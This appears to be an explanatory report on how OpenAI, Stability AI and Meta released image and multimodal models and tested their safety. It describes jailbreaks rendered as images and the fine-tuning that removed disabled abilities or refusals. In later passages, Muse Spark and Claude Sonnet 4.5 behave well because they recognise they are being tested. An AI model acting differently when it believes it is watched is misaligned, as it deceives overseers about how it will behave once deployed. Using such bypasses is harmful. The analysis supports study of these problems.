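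Over a thousand other people tested GPT-4V for three months. OpenAI studied samples of their prompts from July and August to see how often they asked the model to identify someone, give medical advice or solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. About 20% of the sampled prompts asked for a general explanation or description of an image, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?"

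### The tests before launch

OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to identify people, to state sensitive traits such as race, or to draw conclusions that a photograph couldn't support. It reported these results:

| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Identifying a person from a photograph | More than 98% |
| Advice on illegal activity | 97.2% |
| Unsupported conclusions, such as someone's personality | 100% |
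| Forbidden requests written in a screenshot | 100%, with an additional refusal system |

OpenAI gave no sample sizes for these percentages, and outsiders could not tell how difficult the prompts were. The company also said it had reduced the model's accuracy at identifying people to 0%, but GPT-4V may still have had the ability. Training a model to decline a question usually leaves its knowledge in place, and OpenAI had also tested how well GPT-4V recognised prominent people without refusals.

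OpenAI tested GPT-4V by converting known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) into pictures of text. The risk is related to the typographic attack on CLIP, but with GPT-4V the written words could also act as instructions. OpenAI also added software that extracts any writing from an uploaded image and checks it as if the user had typed it.

Another method replaced words with pictures, such as a photograph of a knife for "kill". OpenAI used this method to build both tests and training examples, so a high refusal rate on such prompts might overstate how well the model would handle a different trick.

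OpenAI used FairFace to test GPT-4V, as it had with CLIP, and found that the model recognised race, gender and age about equally well across groups. OpenAI acknowledged that equal accuracy might not prevent unequal harm, as CLIP's labels for faces had shown, and made the model refuse most requests about sensitive traits.

Outside experts found problems that the percentages didn't show. GPT-4V could misread which side of the body a medical scan showed, so OpenAI judged it unfit for any medical use. The model also gave flawed instructions for making a dangerous synthetic opioid. When shown several state flags and asked where to move, it tended to recommend the state whose flag came first. It usually refused to write about well-known hate groups when the user named them, but could praise a less familiar one when shown only its symbol. OpenAI added refusals for some of this hateful material and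 launched the model knowing that the refusals didn't cover all of it.

All of this evidence was behavioural. Months of use by blind people and software developers gave OpenAI a better idea of what ordinary users would ask than a laboratory test could have. But the system card reports no examination of GPT-4V's internal features like the one OpenAI had done on CLIP.

### From blocking public figures to allowing them

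OpenAI remained strict about images of real people with DALL·E 3 in October 2023. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes removing public figures' names from prompts and maintaining lists of blocked terms. It also revisits the problem of filters that remove too many images of women.

The policy changed in March 2025, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator called 4o image generation. OpenAI (2025) explains that, unlike DALL·E 2, it is an autoregressive model, meaning it generates a picture piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. It could also transform pictures that users uploaded. Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, highlighted a passage saying that OpenAI would no longer block pictures of adult public figures, but would apply the same safeguards it used for edits to uploaded photographs of real people. OpenAI had rejected both kinds of request in 2022.

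Public figures could instead ask OpenAI not to allow pictures of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* quotes Joanne Jang, who by then oversaw model behaviour at the company, as arguing that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Three years earlier, she had written the post in which she asked DALL·E 2's users not to share realistic faces. Her 2025 argument was about who should decide, and it doesn't depend on finding that deepfakes had become less harmful.

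OpenAI still releases some models gradually. When it launched its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, it invited only a limited number of users at first. The *Sora 2 System Card* also describes restrictions on uploading photorealistic pictures of people and a ban on uploading video.

### Checking every picture

By 2026, OpenAI relied heavily on checking individual requests and images. OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) describes one check on the prompt before generation and another on uploaded and finished images. OpenAI tested these checks with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and an automated grader judged the results. The model also has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons about a request before generating an image.

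| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke OpenAI's rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 of 685 (96.1%) | 406 of 464 (87.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The two modes had almost the same rate of forbidden images after the checks. Thinking mode produced far fewer to begin with because OpenAI had trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe picture, but the checks missed a larger share of those it produced. Someone running the standard model without the checks would have got a forbidden image from more than a fifth of these prompts.

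OpenAI also asked the model for images, such as infographics, that might help a beginner make biological toxins, and a bioweapons expert reviewed them. A few were accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with "High" biological capability, a level in its framework for severe risks.

For the next version, in September, OpenAI adapted tests it had written for language models. It had the image generator draw its working and final answer in a picture, then graded only the answer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), neither version reached the High level in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

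In that card's test of harmful prompts, the two versions showed users a forbidden image 1.09% and 1.41% of the time, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The differences were not statistically significant. Images 2.0 also did worse here than in April, which suggests the tests were different, so rates from separate cards aren't comparable.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* shows that the company began rolling out the model across its ChatGPT products on the day of the announcement, without a waiting list like DALL·E 2's. OpenAI marks the pictures with an invisible watermark and metadata recording their origin. It has since added a card for Images 2.6 to its *Deployment safety* page.

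In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI says it filters the training data for personal information and harmful material, but doesn't say how much it removed or whether the filtering changed how the model portrays women. In 2022, OpenAI had published a measurement of this effect and a way to correct it. Neither the 2.0 nor the 2.5 card reports a test of demographic bias or any evidence from inside the model.

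## Stable Diffusion: the weights published for everyone

Stable Diffusion became free to download in August 2022, while OpenAI was still inviting people from a waiting list to use DALL·E 2, a similar image generator. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, a High Court judgment in London, Smith (2025) traces Stable Diffusion to research by CompVis, a university group in Germany, and Patrick Esser of the software company Runway. The start-up Stability AI provided the computing power, helped develop the model and publicised the launch.

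These groups didn't all publish the same versions.

| Version | Date | Who published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | August 2022 | CompVis |
| 1.5 | October 2022 | Runway |
| 2.0 | November 2022 | Stability AI |
| 2.1 | December 2022 | Stability AI |
| XL 1.0 | July 2023 | Stability AI |
| 1.6 | November 2023 | Nobody (hosted access only) |

### Small enough to run at home

Stable Diffusion makes a picture by removing noise, as GLIDE does, but it works on a compressed version of the picture. A separate network, called an autoencoder, learns to compress pictures and rebuild them. A 512 × 512 picture has three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 numbers in total. The autoencoder reduces these to a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each point, or 16,384. The main network therefore handles 48 times fewer numbers at each step, and the autoencoder expands the result into a full picture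 at the end.

According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card, which many gaming computers had. This made the release much more open in practice than the release of a model that needs a data centre.

Stable Diffusion interpreted prompts with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, according to the model card for CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1*. CLIP ViT-L/14 had been public for seven months. OpenAI's work on CLIP's neurons was of limited help in assessing Stable Diffusion, because those neurons were in the image encoder, which Stable Diffusion did not use.

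### Twelve days between researchers and the public

Stability AI and its partners first gave the weights to researchers, on 10 August 2022. Just over a thousand researchers received them, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Separately, more than 10,000 people were testing the model and making 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The public release followed on 22 August. By comparison, OpenAI took almost six months to open DALL·E 2 to everyone.

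Access didn't stay limited to researchers for the full twelve days. ActuIA reported that the model leaked before the public release and that users of the forum 4chan generated nude images with it. Stability AI said it had used data from the beta tests to prepare the release, but didn't say what it had learned or what result would have delayed it. OpenAI had given a rate of misuse for DALL·E 2, but neither of Stability AI's August announcements gave one or mentioned any study of the model's internal features.

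The developers relied on a licence and on advice to users as safeguards. The licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, allowed commercial use but prohibited certain harmful uses, and anyone who passed the model on had to pass on the licence too. CompVis recommended adding more safety measures before using the weights in a product, and wrote that the weights "are research artifacts and should be treated as such."

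The other safeguard was a classifier that checked each finished picture. Stability AI included it by default, but it was separate from the weights and ran on the user's computer, so users could remove it. The company said it was meant to remove "outputs that may not be desired by the model user". Such a filter can help someone avoid seeing a nude image by accident, but it does little to stop someone who is trying to make one.

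Two weeks before the public release, Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, raised a related problem in a chat that Smith quotes. He said people could generate horrible things with the unfiltered model and post them as the work of "Stable Diffusion", although Stability AI's hosted service would have blocked them. He suggested giving the model and the service different names, but the developers kept one name for both.

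The hosted service, DreamStudio, opened to the public at the same time. By mid-October it had more than 1.5 million users, and people had downloaded the open version more than 200,000 times. These company figures suggest that most early users didn't run the weights themselves, though one download could run an app that many people used.

### Reasons for openness, and objections

In August, Stability AI said it wanted to "democratize" image generation by letting people run the model on ordinary hardware. It later argued in a statement to Congress that open releases let developers adapt a model and build new applications on it (Stability AI, 2023). The company's *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight* quotes chief executive Emad Mostaque as saying that open models and datasets would improve safety through transparency and increase competition.

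The argument about access was right. A week after the launch, Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from DALL·E was that "they released the whole thing". The safety argument depends on what outsiders find and whether anyone can still act on those findings, and the training data later became a severe test of that argument.

Critics were mainly worried about pictures of real people. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, at MIT, objected that the model made it almost effortless to produce sexual images of a specific person for blackmail or harassment. They also blamed a pattern in which OpenAI described a new system and others then built open copies. On this view, OpenAI could contribute to the risk by showing what was possible, even if it kept DALL·E 2's weights private.

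On 22 September, Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, asked the national security adviser and the White House science office to act against such releases. She suggested export controls and said that people had already used the model to make pornography of real people and pictures of beaten Asian women. She acknowledged that nobody could know how many illegal images people were making on their own computers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) opposed her call for restrictions.

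### The dispute over version 1.5

Stability AI had promised a version 1.5 but held it back for weeks. Daniel Jeffries, then its chief information officer, said in October that regulators and the public had asked for more attention to security, and that the company wanted to stop people from using the model illegally or to hurt others. This was a change of approach for the company, which had released Stable Diffusion to the public twelve days after releasing it to researchers.

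Runway then published version 1.5 on its own Hugging Face page. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down. Hugging Face staff member julien-c announced publicly in *Legal issue(s)* that Stability AI had called the release a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face said it didn't know what the two companies had agreed, so it marked the page as disputed and asked both to respond there.

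Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach. He described version 1.5 as a continuation of research by Esser and Robin Rombach of CompVis, noted that the model had an open licence, and thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model." Stability AI withdrew its request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

The licence gave Runway a strong position. As one user pointed out in the thread, version 1.5 was version 1.2 trained further, and the licence for the earlier weights let anyone distribute modified versions. Runway may still have promised Stability AI that it would wait, but neither company published such an agreement.

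In the Getty case, Stability AI argued that CompVis, not Stability AI, had published versions 1.1 to 1.4 for download, and Smith agreed. The licence named Rombach, Esser and "contributors" as the copyright owners, and the files were on pages that CompVis controlled. Smith held that funding and helping with the work didn't make Stability AI directly responsible for that release. By 2024, Stability AI was also describing version 1.5 as Runway's release, two years after calling it a leak.

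OpenAI could stage the release of GPT-2 and CLIP because it controlled the timetable. When several organisations hold the weights, any one of them can end the delay for the others by publishing. They need to agree before training on who may publish, who can postpone a release, and who may have copies in the meantime. Mostaque had seen part of the risk in July, when he told colleagues that he didn't trust "model checkpoint proliferation ahead of launch" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights during training). But the partners either had no binding agreement about version 1.5 or didn't make one public.

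A longer delay would probably have done little good. Version 1.4 was already on people's computers, and any new restriction in version 1.5 would have affected only those who upgraded. Runway's release therefore added little risk compared with the original release in August.

### What version 2 left out

Stability AI published version 2.0 on 24 November 2022. Training it from scratch let the company change what the model learned rather than rely on a removable filter. The company screened the training pictures with a LAION detector that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a picture contains sexual material, and set a cautious limit of 0.1.

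The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes Mostaque's explanation: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model". An image generator can combine subjects that never appeared together in training, such as an astronaut and a horse. A model that has learned to draw both children and sexual content may therefore be able to produce abuse images even if its training data contained none. A hosted service can try to block the combination, but the developer of an open model has to remove one of the two subjects. OpenAI had removed people from the public version of GLIDE, and Stability AI removed sexual content.

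Many users were angry, and *A Top A.I. Art Generator’s Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work* (Whiddington, 2022) reported that some called the changes censorship. They complained about the missing nudity and the model's reduced ability to imitate particular artists and draw celebrities. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) distinguished the effects of the filtered data from those of a new text encoder.

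Stability AI had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION's public data, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* also describes. If an encoder's training data seldom paired an artist's name with that artist's work, typing the name does little to guide the image generator toward the artist's style. OpenAI's private dataset probably contained more such pairs, but outsiders couldn't check. Part of what users liked about version 1 thus came from data that neither they nor Stability AI had seen.

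The filter also had a side effect like the one OpenAI had found with DALL·E 2. Stability AI acknowledged that it had removed many harmless pictures of people, which made the model worse at drawing them. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1, made by training version 2.0 further with a much looser limit of 0.98. If further training could restore a weakened ability so quickly, others with the weights and suitable pictures could use it to add abilities Stability AI wanted to keep out.

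Users who disliked version 2 could also keep using version 1.5, a choice DALL·E 2's users did not have when OpenAI changed its filters. During the October dispute, one user had predicted that restrictions would lead fewer people to upgrade and would split the community between versions.

### Abuse images in the training data

All versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web links to images with their captions. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of these links led to images of child sexual abuse. Cybernetic Forests' *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI* puts the number of verified cases at more than 1,000.

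That is roughly one link in six million, so checking random samples by hand would almost certainly have missed them. Thiel relied mainly on software that compares pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The software can't recognise abuse images that haven't been fingerprinted, and many of the links no longer worked by 2023, so the true number was probably higher.

The finding doesn't establish how many of these images were in each model's training data. Stability AI and CompVis trained the models on selected parts of LAION-5B, and the strict filter for version 2.0 probably excluded much of this material. The finding also doesn't show how much the images affected what the models could produce, since a model can also combine subjects it learned separately.

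Thiel could do this work because LAION had published its links. Nobody outside OpenAI could have examined DALL·E 2's training data in the same way, which supports Mostaque's argument about transparency. But LAION had released the dataset in March 2022, and by the time Thiel's report came out, people had been downloading models trained on it for sixteen months.

LAION took the dataset offline that month. In August 2024 it published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 2,236 links to suspected abuse material removed. It couldn't delete copies of the old list that others had made, and changing the list had no effect on models already trained on it.

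Stability AI eventually stopped offering versions 1 and 2 through its servers. Runway removed its Hugging Face page for version 1.5, which broke links and took away the official source, but the model remained easy to get. A Hugging Face user, ZXC172, offers an archived copy of the weights in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*.

### Harm from open and hosted generators

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford searched two model-sharing websites and found almost 35,000 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model, that people had fine-tuned to depict a specific person. These versions had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% depicted women, and many of the descriptions indicated that they were meant for making intimate images without consent. The targets included Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers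 as well as celebrities.

This is close to what Casper and colleagues had feared. Removing famous people from the original training data wouldn't have prevented it, because a user can supply photographs of anyone. The study counted models and downloads, but nobody knows how many images people made with the models or how many victims there were.

Hosted systems can also cause harm on a large scale. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its hosted chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Users needed no technical skill and could post their requests under someone's photograph.

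Comparing 15 million downloads with 3 million images would be misleading. Much abuse involves open models, which is unsurprising because so many people use them. Stability AI claimed in 2024 that its models were behind up to 80% of all AI-generated images. Without reliable counts of both total use and abuse, researchers can't say which kind of access leads to more harm per user.

The Grok case does show that keeping the weights private protects people only if the company enforces suitable limits. After widespread criticism, X restricted image generation to paying users and then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Those limits came too late for the people already pictured, but X could impose them on every user at once, which the makers of Stable Diffusion could not do.

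## Meta from Chameleon to Muse: withheld abilities and withheld models

Stability AI and its partners published a complete image generator, but in June 2024 Meta released only part of Chameleon, a family of models it had trained to read and produce any mix of text and images. Meta (2024) published the weights of two versions, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, under a research-only licence. These versions could read images but answered only in text. Meta did not release the image generation model.

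### One stream of tokens

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Chameleon's design, which Tom's Guide's *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model* describes as fully token-based, does the same with pictures. The usual method has three steps:

1. An encoder turns each small region of the picture into a list of numbers *v*.
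2. It compares *v* with a codebook of standard lists *c₁*, *c₂* and so on, and picks the closest, which is the *k* that minimises ‖*v* − *cₖ*‖².
3. It replaces the region with the number *k*, which has its own place in the vocabulary alongside the words.

An article with pictures between its paragraphs then becomes one long sequence, and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. To make a picture, it predicts picture tokens one after another, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. GLIDE and Stable Diffusion instead make pictures by removing noise. Meta said its unified approach made the model easier to design, maintain and scale.

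### Switching off image output

At each step, the network gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *zᵢ*. The probability of choosing that token is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

A developer can stop the model from generating images by making the scores of all image tokens so low that it never chooses one. Users could easily undo this if it were done only in the software around the model, but the developer can also do it in the weights. The last layer typically has a separate row of weights for each token, so the developer can overwrite only the rows for image tokens. In its announcement, Meta said it had "safety tuned" the published models, but not how it had disabled image output.

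These rows are a tiny part of the model. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 8,192 picture tokens and 4,096 weights per row, they contain about 34 million weights, or 0.5% of the total. The rest of the network keeps most of what it learned about how pictures fit together, and it needs much of that knowledge to read pictures.

Outside researchers later restored image output with a modest amount of further training. Disabling an output therefore stops people who use a model as released, but it is a weak barrier against anyone willing to train it further. OpenAI had filtered images of people out of the training data for the public version of GLIDE, so there was no hidden ability to draw people for anyone to restore.

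Meta said it held back Chameleon's image generator because "risks remain" despite its steps to develop the models responsibly, but it named no risk and cited no test. It hoped the published models would encourage researchers to design "new detection and mitigation strategies". That hope is slightly odd, since researchers need samples of a model's images to develop ways to detect them.

Meta didn't treat every kind of output this way. Later in 2024 it published the weights of Spirit LM, which handles speech and text in a single stream of tokens, much as Chameleon handles pictures and text. The Decoder's *Spirit LM* reports that the model could produce speech and that an expressive version conveyed emotion. Fake speech can also deceive people, so Meta evidently had no general rule against publishing models that produce realistic media.

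### The Llama models

Meta's best-known open models were the Llama family. Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, added image understanding in versions with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters. Like the published Chameleon models, these versions produced text. In April 2025 Meta published Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models* (2026).

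At the same time, Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model with nearly 2 trillion parameters. Meta had used it to help train Maverick, but did not publish Behemoth's weights because, Meta said, it was still in training. OpenAI, by contrast, held back CLIP models that were already finished. Meta's stated reason doesn't show whether it considered Behemoth dangerous.

Meta made safety a clearer part of its public reasoning that July. In an essay on "personal superintelligence", chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose’*). He was writing about the risks of future systems, and his remark doesn't explain why Behemoth stayed private.

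Meta also had commercial reasons to reconsider. In June 2025 it spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. *Life After Llama*, an analysis of the change in strategy, argues that Meta was positioning itself to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. A company that sells access to a model has a reason not to give its rivals the weights. In December, Bloomberg's sources said Meta planned to keep future models closed.

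### Meta's test for release

In early 2025, Meta published a Frontier AI Framework that set conditions for releasing its most capable models. Sohail's *Meta Has Mentioned In A New Policy Document Titled ‘Frontier AI Framework’* summarised it as a promise not to release a model that carries too much risk. Under the framework, Meta would hold back a "high" risk model until it had reduced the risk to moderate, and stop developing a "critical" risk model.

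Meta later revised the document and renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. For each area it describes threat scenarios, such as a small group with little or moderate skill succeeding at the complex laboratory work needed to make a weapon. Meta then assigns each model a level.

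| Level | When a model reaches it | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Deploy it |
| High | Deploying it could substantially contribute to one | Deploy it only if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to one, or deployment would make one possible that nobody could otherwise carry out, and no safeguard would work | Continue developing or deploy it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

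The new wording sounds more permissive, but it changes little in practice for a high-risk model, because both versions let Meta go ahead once its safeguards work.

Meta usually assigns the risk level by testing a version of the model without safeguards. For cyberattacks, it starts with simple hacking puzzles. If the model's chance of solving a puzzle in ten attempts is below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise the model provisionally counts as high-risk, and Meta runs harder tests, such as breaking into a realistic company network without setting off any alarms. A model reaches the 75% threshold if it solves a puzzle on only about 13% of attempts, because its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, where *p* is its chance of success on each attempt.

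The framework also gives an example of when safeguards are good enough. On one set of questions related to biological weapons, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% when testers use known tricks to get around its refusals. Meta says it may raise these thresholds when the risk is greater. The thresholds still seem low for a model that could help someone make a weapon, since a determined user can keep trying.

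Before releasing open weights, Meta also has to consider people who might train the model further. The framework therefore calls for a kind of worst-case fine-tuning test, which measures how dangerous a model could become after training on hazardous subjects. This makes it much harder for a high-risk model to qualify for open release, because fine-tuning may remove the refusals that lower a hosted model's risk to moderate.

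Meta's framework includes a harm only if people couldn't already cause it with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Kapoor and colleagues' concept of marginal risk, by contrast, also takes existing AI models into account. Meta tests comparable models and uses the results as context, but a harm can still meet its definition of catastrophic if those models already make it possible.

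The framework would probably not have settled whether to release Chameleon's image generator, because it covers only harms that are catastrophic and either immediate or impossible to reverse. Fake photographs and sexual images of real people can do serious damage without meeting that standard, and Meta leaves such harms to its other safety processes. When Meta says that a multimodal model has passed the framework, readers therefore learn little about the kinds of harm that worried Stable Diffusion's critics.

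### Muse Spark without its weights

On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from the lab that Wang led. The model, which Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes as a "natively multimodal reasoning model", powered the Meta AI assistant. Meta didn't publish the weights, and it offered outside developers only a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) called this more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to make future versions open.

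Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave the best available account of why Meta was waiting. According to unnamed sources, the company wanted to keep some pieces of its new models proprietary before opening versions of them, and to make sure that they didn't add new levels of safety risk. Meta therefore probably had both commercial and safety motives, though the report doesn't show which mattered more.

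Meta attributed Muse Spark's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to pretraining data filtering, safety training, and system-level guardrails. If Meta published the weights, the data filtering would probably be the hardest of the three for users to undo.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a version of Muse Spark from shortly before the launch and found more "evaluation awareness" than in any other model it had tested. Muse Spark often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it. Meta's framework lists evaluation awareness as a route to losing control of a model, since a model that behaves well only in tests could mislead its developer about how it will behave later.

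Apollo's finding is especially serious for a developer that relies on behavioural tests, because it weakens the evidence from the other tests too. Interpretability could help, because researchers could look for features that are active when the model recognises a test, suppress them, and see whether it still behaves honestly. It is unclear whether Meta did anything like this before launching Muse Spark. The framework requires Meta to disclose changes in training that make a model less interpretable, including signs that training has led it to obscure its reasoning. But written reasoning is also model output, and reading it doesn't reveal what the features inside the network are doing.

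Meta also questioned the next version directly. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* has sections on interviews with the model before and during deployment, and on whether it acknowledges earlier misbehaviour. These are behavioural tests too, and a model that recognises a test may also recognise an interview.

### What Meta delayed

On 15 September, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security." He was responding to calls for the industry to slow down, and presented the delay as Meta's own initiative.

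It isn't clear what Zuckerberg meant by "Muse". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes it as an AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes it as Meta's personal AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user. Infobae is probably right. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) says that the company's new Muse Wonder model will "soon power more of Muse", which makes sense only if Muse is a product that runs on Meta's models.

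Delaying an agent is a different decision from withholding weights. An agent with access to someone's messages and calendar can leak private information or follow instructions hidden in a document, even if nobody outside Meta has the weights. In his post, Zuckerberg didn't name any test that had failed or any problem that Meta had fixed. The post is good evidence that Meta says it was willing to delay a product for safety, but it doesn't explain why Muse Spark launched without open weights.

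### Muse Glimmer, an open model taught by a closed one

Meta resumed releasing open-weight models on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. Digital Trends' *Meta’s new AI model runs entirely offline* reports that the model accepts text and images but outputs only text. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets people modify the model and use it commercially, unlike Chameleon's research licence.

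Meta trained Glimmer mainly on the outputs of Muse Spark, according to Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model you can run*. This technique, called distillation, gives the smaller model more to learn from than the right answer alone. For the next token in a text, the large model might give "cat" a probability of 70%, "kitten" 25%, and everything else 5%. If *pᵢ* is the large model's probability for token *i* and *qᵢ* is the small model's, training typically minimises

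−Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. The small model therefore also learns that "kitten" was nearly right.

Glimmer is a kind of partial release, because Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights but published a model trained to imitate it. Distillation can pass on both good and bad behaviors from the large model, though a model of 30 billion parameters can't reproduce everything a much larger one does. Meta also trained Glimmer further after the distillation, so outsiders can't assume that Muse Spark shares a flaw they find in Glimmer.

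Glimmer is also far easier to run than Meta's larger models. Its weights normally need more than 55 gigabytes of memory, but Meta reduced this to under 20 by storing each weight in about 4 bits. The most compressed version fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card and loses about 1% of its accuracy.

Few details of how Meta tested the model are public. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) says that Meta evaluated it against the standards in its own framework for assessing open-weight models, but doesn't list the tests or results. It is also unclear whether Meta examined Glimmer's internal features. Outside researchers can now do so because the weights are public.

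Meta's public case for opening Glimmer was mostly political and commercial. Chinese companies had released strong open models, and Fortune (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as writing that American open models should be "the best globally". He complained that American companies faced more restrictions on training data. These are reasons for Meta to want to publish an open model, but they have no bearing on whether Glimmer was safe to publish.

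Meta also said in August that its independent directors would have authority over the safety criteria for future releases, as eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports. Under the earlier framework, the chief AI officer oversaw the testing, and either he or the director of alignment and risk could approve a release. That officer, Wang, also ran the lab that built the models. Giving directors outside the lab authority over the criteria could make the criteria harder to relax under commercial pressure, but setting them is separate from applying them to each model.

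### Muse Spark opens and Muse Wonder stays hosted

On the day of Glimmer's release, Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its latest model at the time. Ars Technica expected them within a few weeks (*With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). Meta released them as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, a little over nine weeks after the promise. By then it had introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept on its own servers.

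| Model | Launch in 2026 | Takes in | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Text and images | None at launch |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Text and images | 30 billion |
| Muse Wonder | October | Text, images, audio and video | None |
| Muse Spark Open | October | Text, images, audio and video | 816 billion |

Muse Spark Open produces only text, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). In April, Fortune had described the original Muse Spark as able to produce images too, but it may have counted pictures that the assistant made with a separate tool. Meta removed image output from Chameleon, but it probably did not do the same with Muse Spark, because Muse Wonder also answers only in text, and Meta had no need to remove anything from a model it was keeping on its servers.

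The model uses only about 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token. Each specialised layer contains 256 small networks, called experts, and uses eight of them per token. This reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. At one byte per weight, the full model takes 816 gigabytes. Meta adapted it to run on two linked Apple desktops, which can have up to 512 gigabytes of memory each.

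Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because outsiders can modify and run the weights themselves, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). The company said the model had passed release criteria based on its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the name it was using for its safety standards by October. It is unclear how much of the extra training survives fine-tuning.

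Open competitors may have reduced the added risk somewhat. In one coding test that Meta reported, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 85, though Meta's model did better at choosing and using tools. Someone looking for an open model to write harmful software therefore already had a strong alternative. But ordinary coding tests are only a rough guide to a model's hacking ability, and they don't measure its ability in biology.

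Meta reported that it could not rule out Muse Wonder reaching the high-risk level for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but rated the remaining risk with safeguards as moderate or lower, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). If those safeguards would no longer work once the weights were published, the model could be acceptable as a hosted service but not as an open-weight release.

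That is a plausible safety reason for keeping Muse Wonder hosted, and it is better supported than the vague "risks remain" that Meta offered for Chameleon. But it may not be the deciding reason, because Muse Wonder is also Meta's best product and the company sells access to it. Meta's choice between publishing a future model and selling access to it would reveal more about its motives if that model stayed at moderate risk even after worst-case fine-tuning.

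## Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Mythos: interpretability in assessments before release

Apollo Research found in 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark often recognised when it was being tested, a problem Anthropic had already encountered with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2025, as Anthropic prepared to release that model, it repeatedly said that someone seemed to be testing it, and it rarely did anything harmful when it said so. Its behaviour alone couldn't show how much of this good conduct would last outside the tests, so Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internals.

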